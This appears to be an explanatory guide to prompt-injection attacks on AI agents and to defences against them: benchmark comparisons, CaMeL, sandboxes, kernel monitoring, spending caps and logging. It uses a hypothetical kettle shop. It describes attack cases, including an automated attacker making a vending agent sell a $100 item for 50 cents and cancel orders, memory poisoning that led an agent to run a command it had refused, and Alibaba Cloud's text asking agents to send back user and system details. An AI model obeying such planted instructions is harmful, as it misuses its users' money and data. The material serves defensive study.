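GPT-Red also attacked Vendy, a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. Vendy's minimum price was 50 cents for every item, which was too low to protect the expensive stock.

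#### Effect on GPT-5.6

OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6, which resisted some direct attacks far better than GPT-5.1 did. Against one class of attack, the share of attempts resisted rose from 5.2 per cent to 95.9 per cent.

To check that the model hadn't just memorised the attacks, OpenAI trained it on the weaker half of one collection and tested it on the stronger half. It also excluded some sets of tasks from the training, including all those involving advanced coding agents. After training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89 per cent in one. This is good evidence that the training carries over to unfamiliar attacks, but the hardest attacks still often succeeded.

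When OpenAI replayed the human attacks from the 2025 competition, GPT-5.6 resisted every one. OpenAI also reports that the training didn't reduce the model's normal abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less practice with images, with attacks spread over several messages and with jailbreaks, so GPT-5.6 may have gained less protection in those areas.

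### Two tests of GPT-5.6

OpenAI reports that 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, or one in 2,000. But in the Gray Swan benchmark results in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, attackers succeeded against Sol within 15 attempts 20.0 per cent of the time, barely less than the 20.8 per cent for GPT-5.5.

Both results can be true because the 0.05 per cent is for direct attacks, while the benchmark tests indirect ones. OpenAI found that 3.77 per cent of GPT-Red's indirect attacks on Sol succeeded, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). That is close to the 3.1 per cent that Anthropic reported for a single attempt.

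The OpenAI and Gray Swan results disagree mainly on how much the model has improved. OpenAI measured progress largely with attacks from GPT-Red, which also supplied the training attacks, while people wrote the Gray Swan attacks. Training may therefore have helped GPT-5.6 more against GPT-Red's attacks than against those written by people. GPT-5.6's perfect result on the 2025 competition attacks doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the Gray Swan benchmark used newer scenarios and attacks.

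The results for the three versions of GPT-5.6 support this explanation:

| Model | GPT-Red, share of attempts | Gray Swan, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The models' ranking reverses between the two tests. Luna, the cheapest of the three, did best against GPT-Red and worst against the human-written attacks. A company that relied only on OpenAI's test could have chosen Luna for both its price and its apparent safety.

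Anthropic has an interest in a result that makes a competitor look bad. It also tested other companies' models through their public services, so it couldn't tell which extra safeguards were running. But OpenAI later published a similar figure for Sol, 27.0 per cent within 15 attempts, on a larger version of the Gray Swan benchmark with 1,810 attacks.

#### GPT-6

That later result comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, for which the company continued the same kind of training. In OpenAI's own indirect test, the attack success rate fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, an 18-fold reduction. In the Gray Swan benchmark, the rate of success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent, a threefold reduction.

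Counting 15 attempts explains part of the difference. If an attack's chance of success in a scenario falls from 50 to 20 per cent, 15 attempts will still almost always include a success, so the improvement barely affects the figure. OpenAI also ran Astra with its safeguards switched on, so the model's training may not account for all of its improvement. Even so, a threefold improvement on attacks from outside the company is better evidence of progress than anything in the GPT-5.6 results.

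The improvement didn't extend equally to the next model. GPT-6 Sol, released in October, resisted 97.13 per cent of indirect attacks, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). Indirect attacks succeeded 2.87 per cent of the time, almost 14 times as often as on Astra. Both models resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks, so a company that read only that figure would think they were equally safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, covers newer versions of both models, so it is a better starting point for a shop choosing between them now.

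### Claude Opus 5 by type of work

Anthropic tested Opus 5 and earlier models as agents in coding, computer use and browsing. For coding and computer use, Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that improves its attacks with experience, made 200 attempts in each scenario. For browsing, Anthropic used attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts in each scenario. The safeguards were probes for coding and computer use, and auto mode for browsing.

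The table gives the results with thinking switched on. Mythos 5 is a more capable Anthropic model with restricted access.

| Work and model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | With safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Coding: Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Coding: Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
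| Coding: Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Computer use: Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use: Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use: Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Computer use: Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 0.46% | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Browsing: Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Browsing: Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
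| Browsing: Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Browsing: Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 is far more resistant to attacks than Opus 4.8 in all three types of work, even without safeguards. However, a good result in one type doesn't guarantee a good result in another. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in fewer than one in 200 attempts in coding but in almost three in ten in browsing. Turning on thinking for Opus 4.8 without safeguards cut the attack success rate from 17.44 to 7.03 per cent in coding but raised it from 17.8 to 31.5 per cent in browsing.

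The coding figures may be too low for the newest models because Shade developed its coding attacks against earlier models and then used them on the later ones. It developed its computer-use attacks, however, directly on the test cases.

A low average can hide a scenario where attacks succeed much more often. The 0.54 per cent attack success rate for Opus 5 in computer use comes to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario, where the attacker succeeded 7.5 per cent of the time.

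Probes alone removed about 70 per cent of the successful coding attacks on Opus 4.8 but only 28 per cent of those in computer use. For Mythos 5 in coding, the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from eight to 11 when the probes were on. A probe is unlikely to make a model easier to attack, so the increase is probably due to chance, and other small differences in the table may be too.

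In browsing, auto mode made more difference than the choice of model. Opus 4.8 with auto mode was much safer than Opus 5 without it. Anthropic tested the probes and the action classifier only in combination, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the protection. Its browsing product, Claude Cowork, always runs at least the probes, so the figures without safeguards describe the bare model. Users who leave auto mode off probably face a risk between that of the bare model and that with auto mode on.

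The kettle shop rents the model and writes its own harness, so it shouldn't assume it has the probes and auto mode, which Anthropic describes as features of its own products. Unless the shop adds its own screening, the figures without safeguards are the better guide to its risk.

### What zero successes in 1,290 attempts supports

With auto mode on, none of the 1,290 browsing attacks on Opus 5 succeeded. If the attempts were independent, we can be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that the true success rate is below about 0.23 per cent.

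But the test included ten attempts in each scenario. If the ten attempts in a scenario either all succeed or all fail, the test contains only 129 independent observations, and the upper bound rises to about 2.3 per cent. This second bound applies to the chance that a new scenario is vulnerable to the attacks.

The results without safeguards suggest that the second bound is closer to the truth, because attempts in the same scenario are clearly related. If each attempt had an independent 3.7 per cent chance of success, the attackers would have succeeded at least once in about 40 of the 129 scenarios. They succeeded in only 11, where more than 40 per cent of attempts worked.

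Anthropic also found no successful attacks when it repeated the test with thinking switched off. This doesn't lower the second bound much, because the scenarios were the same. The test also doesn't show that Opus 5 is safer than Opus 4.8 with auto mode on, since their results differ by only one successful attack.

Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent was certain to see the attack, which makes the test harder than real browsing. But a professional who spent weeks studying auto mode might find an attack that the testers missed, as Nasr and colleagues did with other defences.

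The browsing results also do not include how often auto mode blocked legitimate actions, which a shop would need to know before adopting a similar safeguard.

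## Limiting what a misled model can do

Training and screening make attacks succeed less often, but a heavily used assistant will probably still follow a planted instruction sooner or later. A company can prepare by limiting the damage a misled model can do. David C advises developers to rely mainly on safeguards that restrict what the system can do and contain no language model. He measures the possible harm from prompt injection by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

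### The privilege rule

David C cites a rule from a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. No company would let a stranger who emails it use its internal tools, so a model that reads the email shouldn't have them either. The rule works even if nobody notices the attack.

In the kettle shop, a logged-in customer can see her own orders and ask for a refund, so the assistant can do the same while it reads her messages. Neither of them can approve the refund. The assistant can only submit a request, which ordinary code checks against the order.

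Once a stranger's review enters the context, the assistant should be able to do only what the stranger could do, which is to read the shop's public pages and post reviews. It loses access to the customer's orders, the notes about her, the refund tool and the messaging tool. If the context contains text from several people, the assistant keeps only the privileges that all of them have.

Like Brauchler's rule, this stops the assistant from reading reviews and then refunding the kettle in the same context. It could handle the refund first and leave the reviews to a separate model call with no tools. The evening run is more restricted. Anyone can send an email, so an agent that has read one can't issue a refund. It can sort the messages and have ordinary code send each customer a link to log in and confirm the request. This is less convenient for customers, but it means a forged email can do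 almost nothing.

The lower privileges have to apply for as long as the text is in use. If the assistant summarises a review in a customer note, any later conversation that loads the note should start with the reviewer's privileges. Even with this rule, a planted review can still make the assistant's answers mislead a customer about cracks.

### How CaMeL handles a request

Some tasks need both untrusted text and a privileged action. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The assistant has to read notes that other people may have edited and then send a private document.

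In April 2023, Simon Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern, which divides work between two models. One plans and uses tools but never receives untrusted text, while the other reads that text but has no tools. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich pointed out that untrusted text could still change what the tools act on. For example, if a user asks for a document to be sent to Bob at the address in some notes, an instruction hidden in the notes could make the reading model return the attacker's address instead, and the planning model would send the document there.

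Their own system, CaMeL, closes this gap by recording where every piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The planning model reads only the employee's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that opens the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
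2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from the notes, the interpreter gives them to the reading model, which has no tools. The model returns a value in a fixed format, such as an email address. The planning model never sees this value and refers to it only by name.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value that depends on other values inherits their labels, so the address counts as coming from the notes.
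5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or denies the call. If Bob's supposed address is unknown, the system can ask the employee before sending anything.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write the usual rule for combining labels as

*ℓ*(*z*) = *ℓ*(*x*) ⊔ *ℓ*(*y*)

Here *z* is a value made from *x* and *y*, *ℓ* is a value's label, and ⊔ combines two labels into the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document and Bob, Cara and Dev may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a summary of both.

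### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can make only the tool calls allowed by a plan that depends on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a step, because the planning model never reads that data or any instructions an attacker has put in it.

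CaMeL's designers say it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted instructions. Other researchers have since tested CaMeL while evaluating their own defences. *APEX* (2026) used AgentDojo and part of another benchmark, ASB, in which the attacker also adds tools. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) used its own test, ORBIT, in which agents type commands on a real computer. The attack figures are the share of test cases in which the attack worked, which for ORBIT means in at least one of five runs.

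| Test | Attack success, no defence | With CaMeL | Tasks completed without an attack, no defence | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (*APEX*) | 17.0% | 1.1% | 88.7% | 76.3% |
| ASB (*APEX*) | 59.8% | 13.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| ORBIT (Kashyap and colleagues) | 97.3% | 45.2% | 98.4% | 77.0% |

CaMeL did much worse on ORBIT than on AgentDojo. In 15 of ORBIT's 126 attack scenarios, the malicious instruction is in the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, but that explains at most 12 percentage points of the gap. Much of the rest may be due to the tools. A plan to run a project's script has only one step, but the script can do almost anything. INFUSE, which also tested agents that typed commands, found no measurable benefit from a defence based on CaMeL's central idea.

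Measurements of how many tasks CaMeL completes vary widely. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 tasks (30 per cent) when there was no attack. *APEX* found a completion rate of 76 per cent on the same benchmark. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their own test software, and they had little reason to tune a rival system carefully. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL needs a precise description of what each tool returns, because the planning model writes its program before seeing any results.

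On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks divided among several agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost 13.4 points on average, so the loss may shrink as models improve. These tests ran without policies on where data may flow. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on those policies halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completes.

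CaMeL also uses more tokens. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without a defence. At those ratios, the shop's 15-cent message would cost about 42 cents.

### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL trusts the user, which suits an employee's assistant better than a public one. A dishonest customer of the kettle shop could ask for a plan that refunds somebody else's order, so the shop would still need its login checks and refund limits. CaMeL also trusts tool descriptions, so it isn't designed to stop a malicious connector that hides instructions in them.

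An attacker who can't change the plan can still falsify the data it uses. If an employee asks the assistant to email today's schedule to a colleague, text planted in the calendar can't add a second recipient, but it can change what the email says. CaMeL is also a poor fit for requests such as "do whatever the supplier's email asks", because the planning model can't write the steps without reading the email.

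Somebody has to write and update the policies, a burden CaMeL's designers acknowledge. Willison worries about any system that expects ordinary users to think about security policies. A policy that checks one tool call at a time also can't easily express a rule about the whole task, such as "every ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed". Nikolaou and colleagues address this by checking the entire plan before it runs and having the planning model repair any plan that breaks a rule.

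Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks data. A program can reveal a secret by skipping a line, but CaMeL updates labels only for the lines that run. They also note that CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound. Their alternative has a computer-checked proof, and an agent built on it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on banking tasks.

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinator put the summary into its message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. That agent's plan included an extra email to the attacker.

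Across five models in a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without a defence and 0.2 per cent with separate CaMeL agents. Every remaining success occurred because a planning model saw data sent between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues then made the agents send instructions and data to each other separately, so that no planning model saw the data. With this change, no attack succeeded in 949 cases per model, but task completion on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points.

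### Six design patterns

A company can use a less elaborate system than CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | Example use | What an attacker may still do |
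|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A support chatbot that links to the customer's last order or password settings | Get the model to choose the wrong action from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Emailing today's schedule to the user's boss | Change the email's text |
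| Map-reduce | A separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Finding this month's invoices in a folder | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted text only by reference | Extracting an address from a document and sending an email to it | Supply a false address |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and tool-less models, as in CaMeL | Formatting a schedule before emailing it | Change the email's text |
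| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Quoting a car's price to a customer who tries to manipulate the model into a discount | Influence the query |

The kettle shop could combine several of these. For the question about cracks, map-reduce would give each review to a separate model call that can answer only "yes" or "no", and ordinary code would count the answers. A planted instruction could then change the total by one at most. For common requests, such as tracking a parcel, an action selector is enough.

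These designs prevent the assistant from doing some useful things. A customer who gets only a count of reviews won't learn that the cracks usually start near the handle. An action selector can't help with a problem its developers didn't anticipate. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider these limits worthwhile, because they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models.

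One of their case studies is a furniture shop's chatbot. They consider planted instructions a small risk there because they assume the chatbot looks up only internal information, not product reviews. The kettle shop could do the same and let customers read the reviews for themselves. Planted reviews would then not reach the model, and the shop would lose almost nothing.

### Sandboxes and outgoing connections

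Agents that run commands need limits on the computer itself. A sandbox is an isolated environment where a program can reach only the files and connections its operator allows. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a system that runs each of an agent's commands in a sandbox. The command can access only permitted folders and doesn't inherit the parent program's settings, which often include passwords. It has no direct network connection, so all its traffic goes through a proxy, a program that checks each request and can block it.

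Sandboxes can be fast. Wang and Zheng (2026) report in *Sandlock* that theirs adds about 5 milliseconds when a program starts. Maintenance is the bigger drawback. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

A sandbox can also have internet access without its operator knowing. *Sandman* (2026) describes a live check of six sandboxes labelled as having no outgoing access. All six could reach the internet, because only a modified version of the software installed the block. A company should therefore test the restriction from inside the sandbox by trying to reach an outside address that it is meant to block.

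The safest starting point for outgoing connections is to block them all, then list exceptions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on company servers, allows an agent to reach the service that looks up internet names, a gateway to its tools and a short list of outside hosts, typically just the model provider. The kettle shop's list would also include its payment company, email service and connector.

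A list of allowed hosts may still permit too much, because one host can offer many services. EchoLeak sent its stolen data through one of Microsoft's own approved services. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a proxy that can also check which page a request is for and whether it reads or sends data. The paper warns that the rules have to fit the task as well as the host. For example, an agent asked to fix a piece of software might find the finished fix in a package registry it is allowed to use for other downloads.

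### Credentials the model never holds

A misled model can't leak a credential it has never seen. In Nvidia's OpenShell, as *Airlock* (2026) describes it, a supervisor outside the sandbox checks each outgoing request against the rules, adds the necessary credential and makes the connection. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* similarly leaves credentials with the tool servers. The agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to call, but an attacker can't steal the credential and use it elsewhere.

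Short-lived credentials limit the damage if one leaks. If the shop's single-customer tokens expired after ten minutes, someone who found one in a log the next day couldn't use it. Expiry doesn't protect against a planted review, because the review takes effect during the conversation, while the token is still valid.

### Argus: stopping actions as they happen

Kashyap and colleagues built Argus, a system that enforces limits on an agent while it runs. Argus works in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program must go through to open a file or a network connection. Developers can add Argus to an existing agent without changing the agent's code.

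Argus first lists the files and sites that the user's request covers. Text from web pages or files can't add to this list. While the agent works, Argus lets routine operations run but pauses those that could do lasting harm, such as sending data, changing files outside the project or deleting older files. If the list doesn't clearly permit a paused operation, a second language model judges whether it fits the request.

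When Argus rejects an operation, it stops only the program responsible. The agent receives notice that its command failed and can try another way to finish the task. Argus also marks any program that reads a password file, and any program that receives data from it. Argus checks marked programs more strictly when they try to send something out.

In the ORBIT results below, attack success is again the share of scenarios in which the attack worked at least once in five runs. A false alarm is an alert during a harmless task.

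| Model | Attack success, no defence | With Argus | False alarms | Tasks completed, without and with Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% | 98.4%, 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% | 100%, 98.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% | 98.4%, 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% | 96.8%, 96.8% |

Argus reduced attack success by an average of 28.6 percentage points and task completion by only 0.7 points. It took an average of 21.2 milliseconds to attach to an agent, not counting any time an operation spends waiting for the second model's verdict.

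The protection is far from complete. Argus worked best against attacks that ran unusual commands or stole passwords. It did much worse when the harmful action resembled ordinary work, such as a web request, because the decision then depended more on the second model. In the three groups of attacks that used web pages, files and search results, it left more than half the scenarios vulnerable for every model except Opus 4.7. Some attacks first tried to shut Argus down, but none succeeded.

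Argus suits a coding agent better than the shop's assistant. The shop's harness has to connect to the payment company for every refund, and a £400 refund looks much like a £40 one at the kernel level. The refund function is a better place to check the amount.

### Spending caps and expected loss

A cap on each refund limits the loss even when every other defence fails. If attackers make *n* attempts, each succeeds with probability *p*, and no success can cost more than *c*, then

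expected loss ≤ *n* × *p* × *c*

Suppose the shop faces 10,000 attempts in a year and 0.2 per cent succeed, the rate for a single attempt on Claude Opus 5 in the July benchmark. The expected number of successes is 10,000 × 0.002 = 20. If the shop caps each refund at £50, the expected loss is at most 20 × £50 = £1,000. If it also sells coffee machines and sets the cap at £800, the expected loss could reach £16,000.

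The shop can change the cap in a minute, but to get the same protection from a better model while keeping the £800 cap, it would need to cut the success rate 16-fold, to 0.0125 per cent.

Twenty successes is only an average. If the attempts are independent, there is about a 95 per cent chance that between 12 and 29 will succeed, which puts the maximum loss between £600 and £1,450 with the lower cap. The uncertainty about *p* matters more. An adaptive attacker who finds a reliable method may succeed in most later attempts, and 5,000 successes at £50 each would cost £250,000. The shop therefore also needs a limit on total refunds, such as £500 a day, so that an attacker can't take more than that in a day, whatever the success rate.

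An attacker can use up this limit, as with the daily budget for the model, and leave nothing for honest customers. An employee can handle those customers' refunds in the meantime.

The same calculation works for private data. If each successful attack can expose only one customer's address, 20 successes expose at most 20 addresses, but if the order lookup can return all 50,000 customers at once, a single success exposes everybody. The limit on records deserves at least as much care as the limit on refunds, because a leaked address can't be taken back, while money can sometimes be recovered.

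### Asking a person to approve

If the model can refund no more than £50 on its own, an employee has to approve the refund for a coffee machine that costs more. This protects the shop only if the employee checks the request before approving it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most commands are safe, so this doesn't prove that people are careless. Better evidence comes from the study described earlier, in which only 13.6 per cent of paid testers refused a dangerous command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

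*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found a similar pattern in 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the request for approval didn't show what the command would do. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often approval prevents one.

Even a careful person may lack the information needed to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may not be part of the action itself. A request to refund £400 for a £400 coffee machine looks normal. To spot the problem, the employee would need to know that the customer never asked for a refund and that the model had just read a stranger's review.

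One response is to ask users for approval less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about how to do the work rather than security, but they show that people pay attention to plans.

Kolluri and colleagues designed an agent, Prudentia, to reduce the number of approval requests. It uses labels like CaMeL's and asks for approval only when an action might break a policy. It can also ask the user to vouch for a source. For example, a user who wants the agent to complete ten tasks listed in an email can confirm once that the email is trustworthy, instead of approving each of the ten actions.

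On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than an earlier system with similar guarantees and completed up to 9 per cent more tasks without any. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this changes the comparison with undefended agents, which appear to complete more tasks partly because tests don't count the approvals they would need in real use.

The experiment counted requests in tasks without an attack and assumed that a person would approve them. It didn't test whether people judge requests less well when they get ten instead of one. Vouching for a source also makes a mistake more serious, because a user who overlooks a planted sentence in the email gives it the same authority as the ten real tasks.

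*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, found that software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they had wanted and whether they could undo it. The kettle shop's code can pay small refunds automatically and send only the few large ones to an employee, along with the order, the customer's own message and any photo. The employee shouldn't have to rely on the model's summary, because a planted instruction may have influenced it. Paying the large refunds the next morning leaves time to cancel any that the employee approved too quickly.

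## Monitoring, repairing and answering for a live feature

A company that runs an AI feature has to detect attacks, repair the weaknesses they exploit and answer to the people they harm. How much effort this deserves depends partly on what attackers do in practice. Published reports of attacks often don't separate detected attempts, successful intrusions and researchers' demonstrations.

### Attempts on the public web

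Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection at 1.2 billion web addresses, then checked the matches, partly by hand. More than half of the matches were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection. That left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two services that scan the internet for exposed servers supplied another 3,312.

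Most of these instructions had purposes other than theft. Website operators had put 80.6 per cent of the archived instructions on their own sites. Some wanted to protect their content from AI crawlers or identify the crawlers, and others wanted models to describe them favourably. Another 17.6 per cent came from people who supply content to a platform, such as employers who post job advertisements. Only 220 instructions (1.8 per cent) were in comments and similar text from users, the category closest to the kettle shop's reviews.

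Khodayari and colleagues also had 13 models summarise web pages to test whether such instructions work. Smaller models followed the instructions in up to 8 per cent of trials when they received a page as plain text. The rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the page kept its structure. A harness that strips out formatting therefore seems to help the attacker, perhaps because it removes the signs that a sentence came from a hidden comment.

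The count is a minimum because a search for known phrases misses unfamiliar wording, and Common Crawl contains no private email and little social media. It also covers only one route to a model.

Google scanned several editions of the same archive and reported in April 2026 that it had found pranks, requests for favourable summaries and attempts to keep AI agents away. A few pages tried to steal data or delete the reader's files, mostly in crude ways that looked like experiments. The number of these malicious pages grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the increase may be small in absolute terms.

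Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint saw a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which it takes as a sign of organised tools.

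### Check Point's figures and the criminal market

Check Point, a security company, screens prompts for its customers. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that detections of long malicious inputs rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1 per cent of observed prompts in May. Detections of short malicious inputs stayed about level.

*Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) repeats this as a fivefold rise in detections of indirect prompt injection. Check Point measured length, and inferred the link to indirect injection because attacks hidden in documents and web pages tend to be long. The inference is reasonable, but AI features also read more long documents than they used to, and each one gives a detector more chances to flag something, rightly or wrongly. The figure also counts detections, so we can't tell from it how many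 attacks would have worked.

Criminals have started to sell tools for this kind of attack. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements and discussions on closed forums, including plans to put instructions in calendar invitations and online advertisements. The forum advertisements show that sellers expect customers, but not that the tools work. Criminals also target people who install agents. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that researchers at the security company ESET found a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets.

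### Intrusions and demonstrations

Several of the successful attacks in Check Point's report worked without deceiving a model. One group stole logins for AI services from more than 30,000 configuration files that developers had accidentally left exposed online. Another hijacked unsecured computing clusters to mine cryptocurrency. A worm, which is malware that copies itself from machine to machine, installed itself permanently inside Claude Code and other coding tools. The shop can reduce these risks with ordinary security work, such as keeping keys out of public files and closing forgotten servers.

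Businesses have also used planted instructions to influence products in live use. Microsoft found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of instructions hidden in links labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking a link could make the user's assistant save a lasting note that the company was a trustworthy source. The count doesn't show how many people's assistants saved the note. Still, a biased recommendation can cost a customer money even if nobody has broken into the system.

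The most alarming stories are usually about demonstrations, which show what an attacker could do but are not evidence that criminals are doing it. In one controlled test, a malicious calendar invitation caused Perplexity's Comet browser to reveal a user's saved passwords. In another, Check Point's researchers sent an OpenClaw agent a series of ordinary chat messages that gradually filled its memory with notes it trusted. The agent then ran a harmful command that it had refused before.

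Few thefts through planted instructions have been confirmed, which is only partly reassuring because a successful attack may look like normal use. A company that keeps no record of what its model read can't tell the two apart afterwards.

### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to AI agents

A planted instruction can also come from a supplier that the agent has good reason to contact. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a case from early December. A developer was using an AI agent with the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud computing provider. After about an hour of normal use, many of the agent's requests began to fail, and some returned a long block of English text addressed to the agent.

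The text asked the agent to send back:

- the computer's login name and the developer's email address
- its internet address and location in the cloud
- the address of the project's code
- the agent's name and model
- its task, instructions, limits and permitted tools

The developer supplied none of this. He checked whether somebody had tampered with the connection. The replies came with a valid certificate for Alibaba's service, and a second program received the same text when it identified itself exactly as the official tool did. These checks suggest that the text came from Alibaba's systems, but they were run on one person's computer, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the result.

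Alibaba Cloud confirmed on 2 December that it had sent such prompts. It said that frequent calls by an AI agent had triggered an anti-abuse measure meant to separate suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use, and that it would use the details only for security. It promised to stop returning these measures as prompts and to act only on conclusive evidence of malicious use.

That explanation doesn't account for the text also appearing in response to a single request. The developer's account may have been flagged after an earlier hour of heavy use, but Alibaba hasn't confirmed this or said whether any agent sent the data. The case is therefore a confirmed attempt to collect information that isn't known to have succeeded.

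Alibaba had a legitimate interest in stopping abuse, but it could have returned an ordinary error and asked the customer to slow down. Asking the agent instead bypassed the person whose data it was. For the kettle shop, the case shows that checking who sent something is not enough. Its connector could have a valid certificate and a good reputation and still return instructions the shop never agreed to.

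### What to log

The harness is the best place to keep a log, because every model call and tool call passes through it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends it as a control point for this reason. For each step, the shop's harness can record:

- the user's message and the model's output
- every other item in the context, with its source
- the model's version and settings, and the tool descriptions it received
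- each tool call, with its values and result
- each call that failed or that a check refused, with the reason
- any approval by an employee, with what the employee saw

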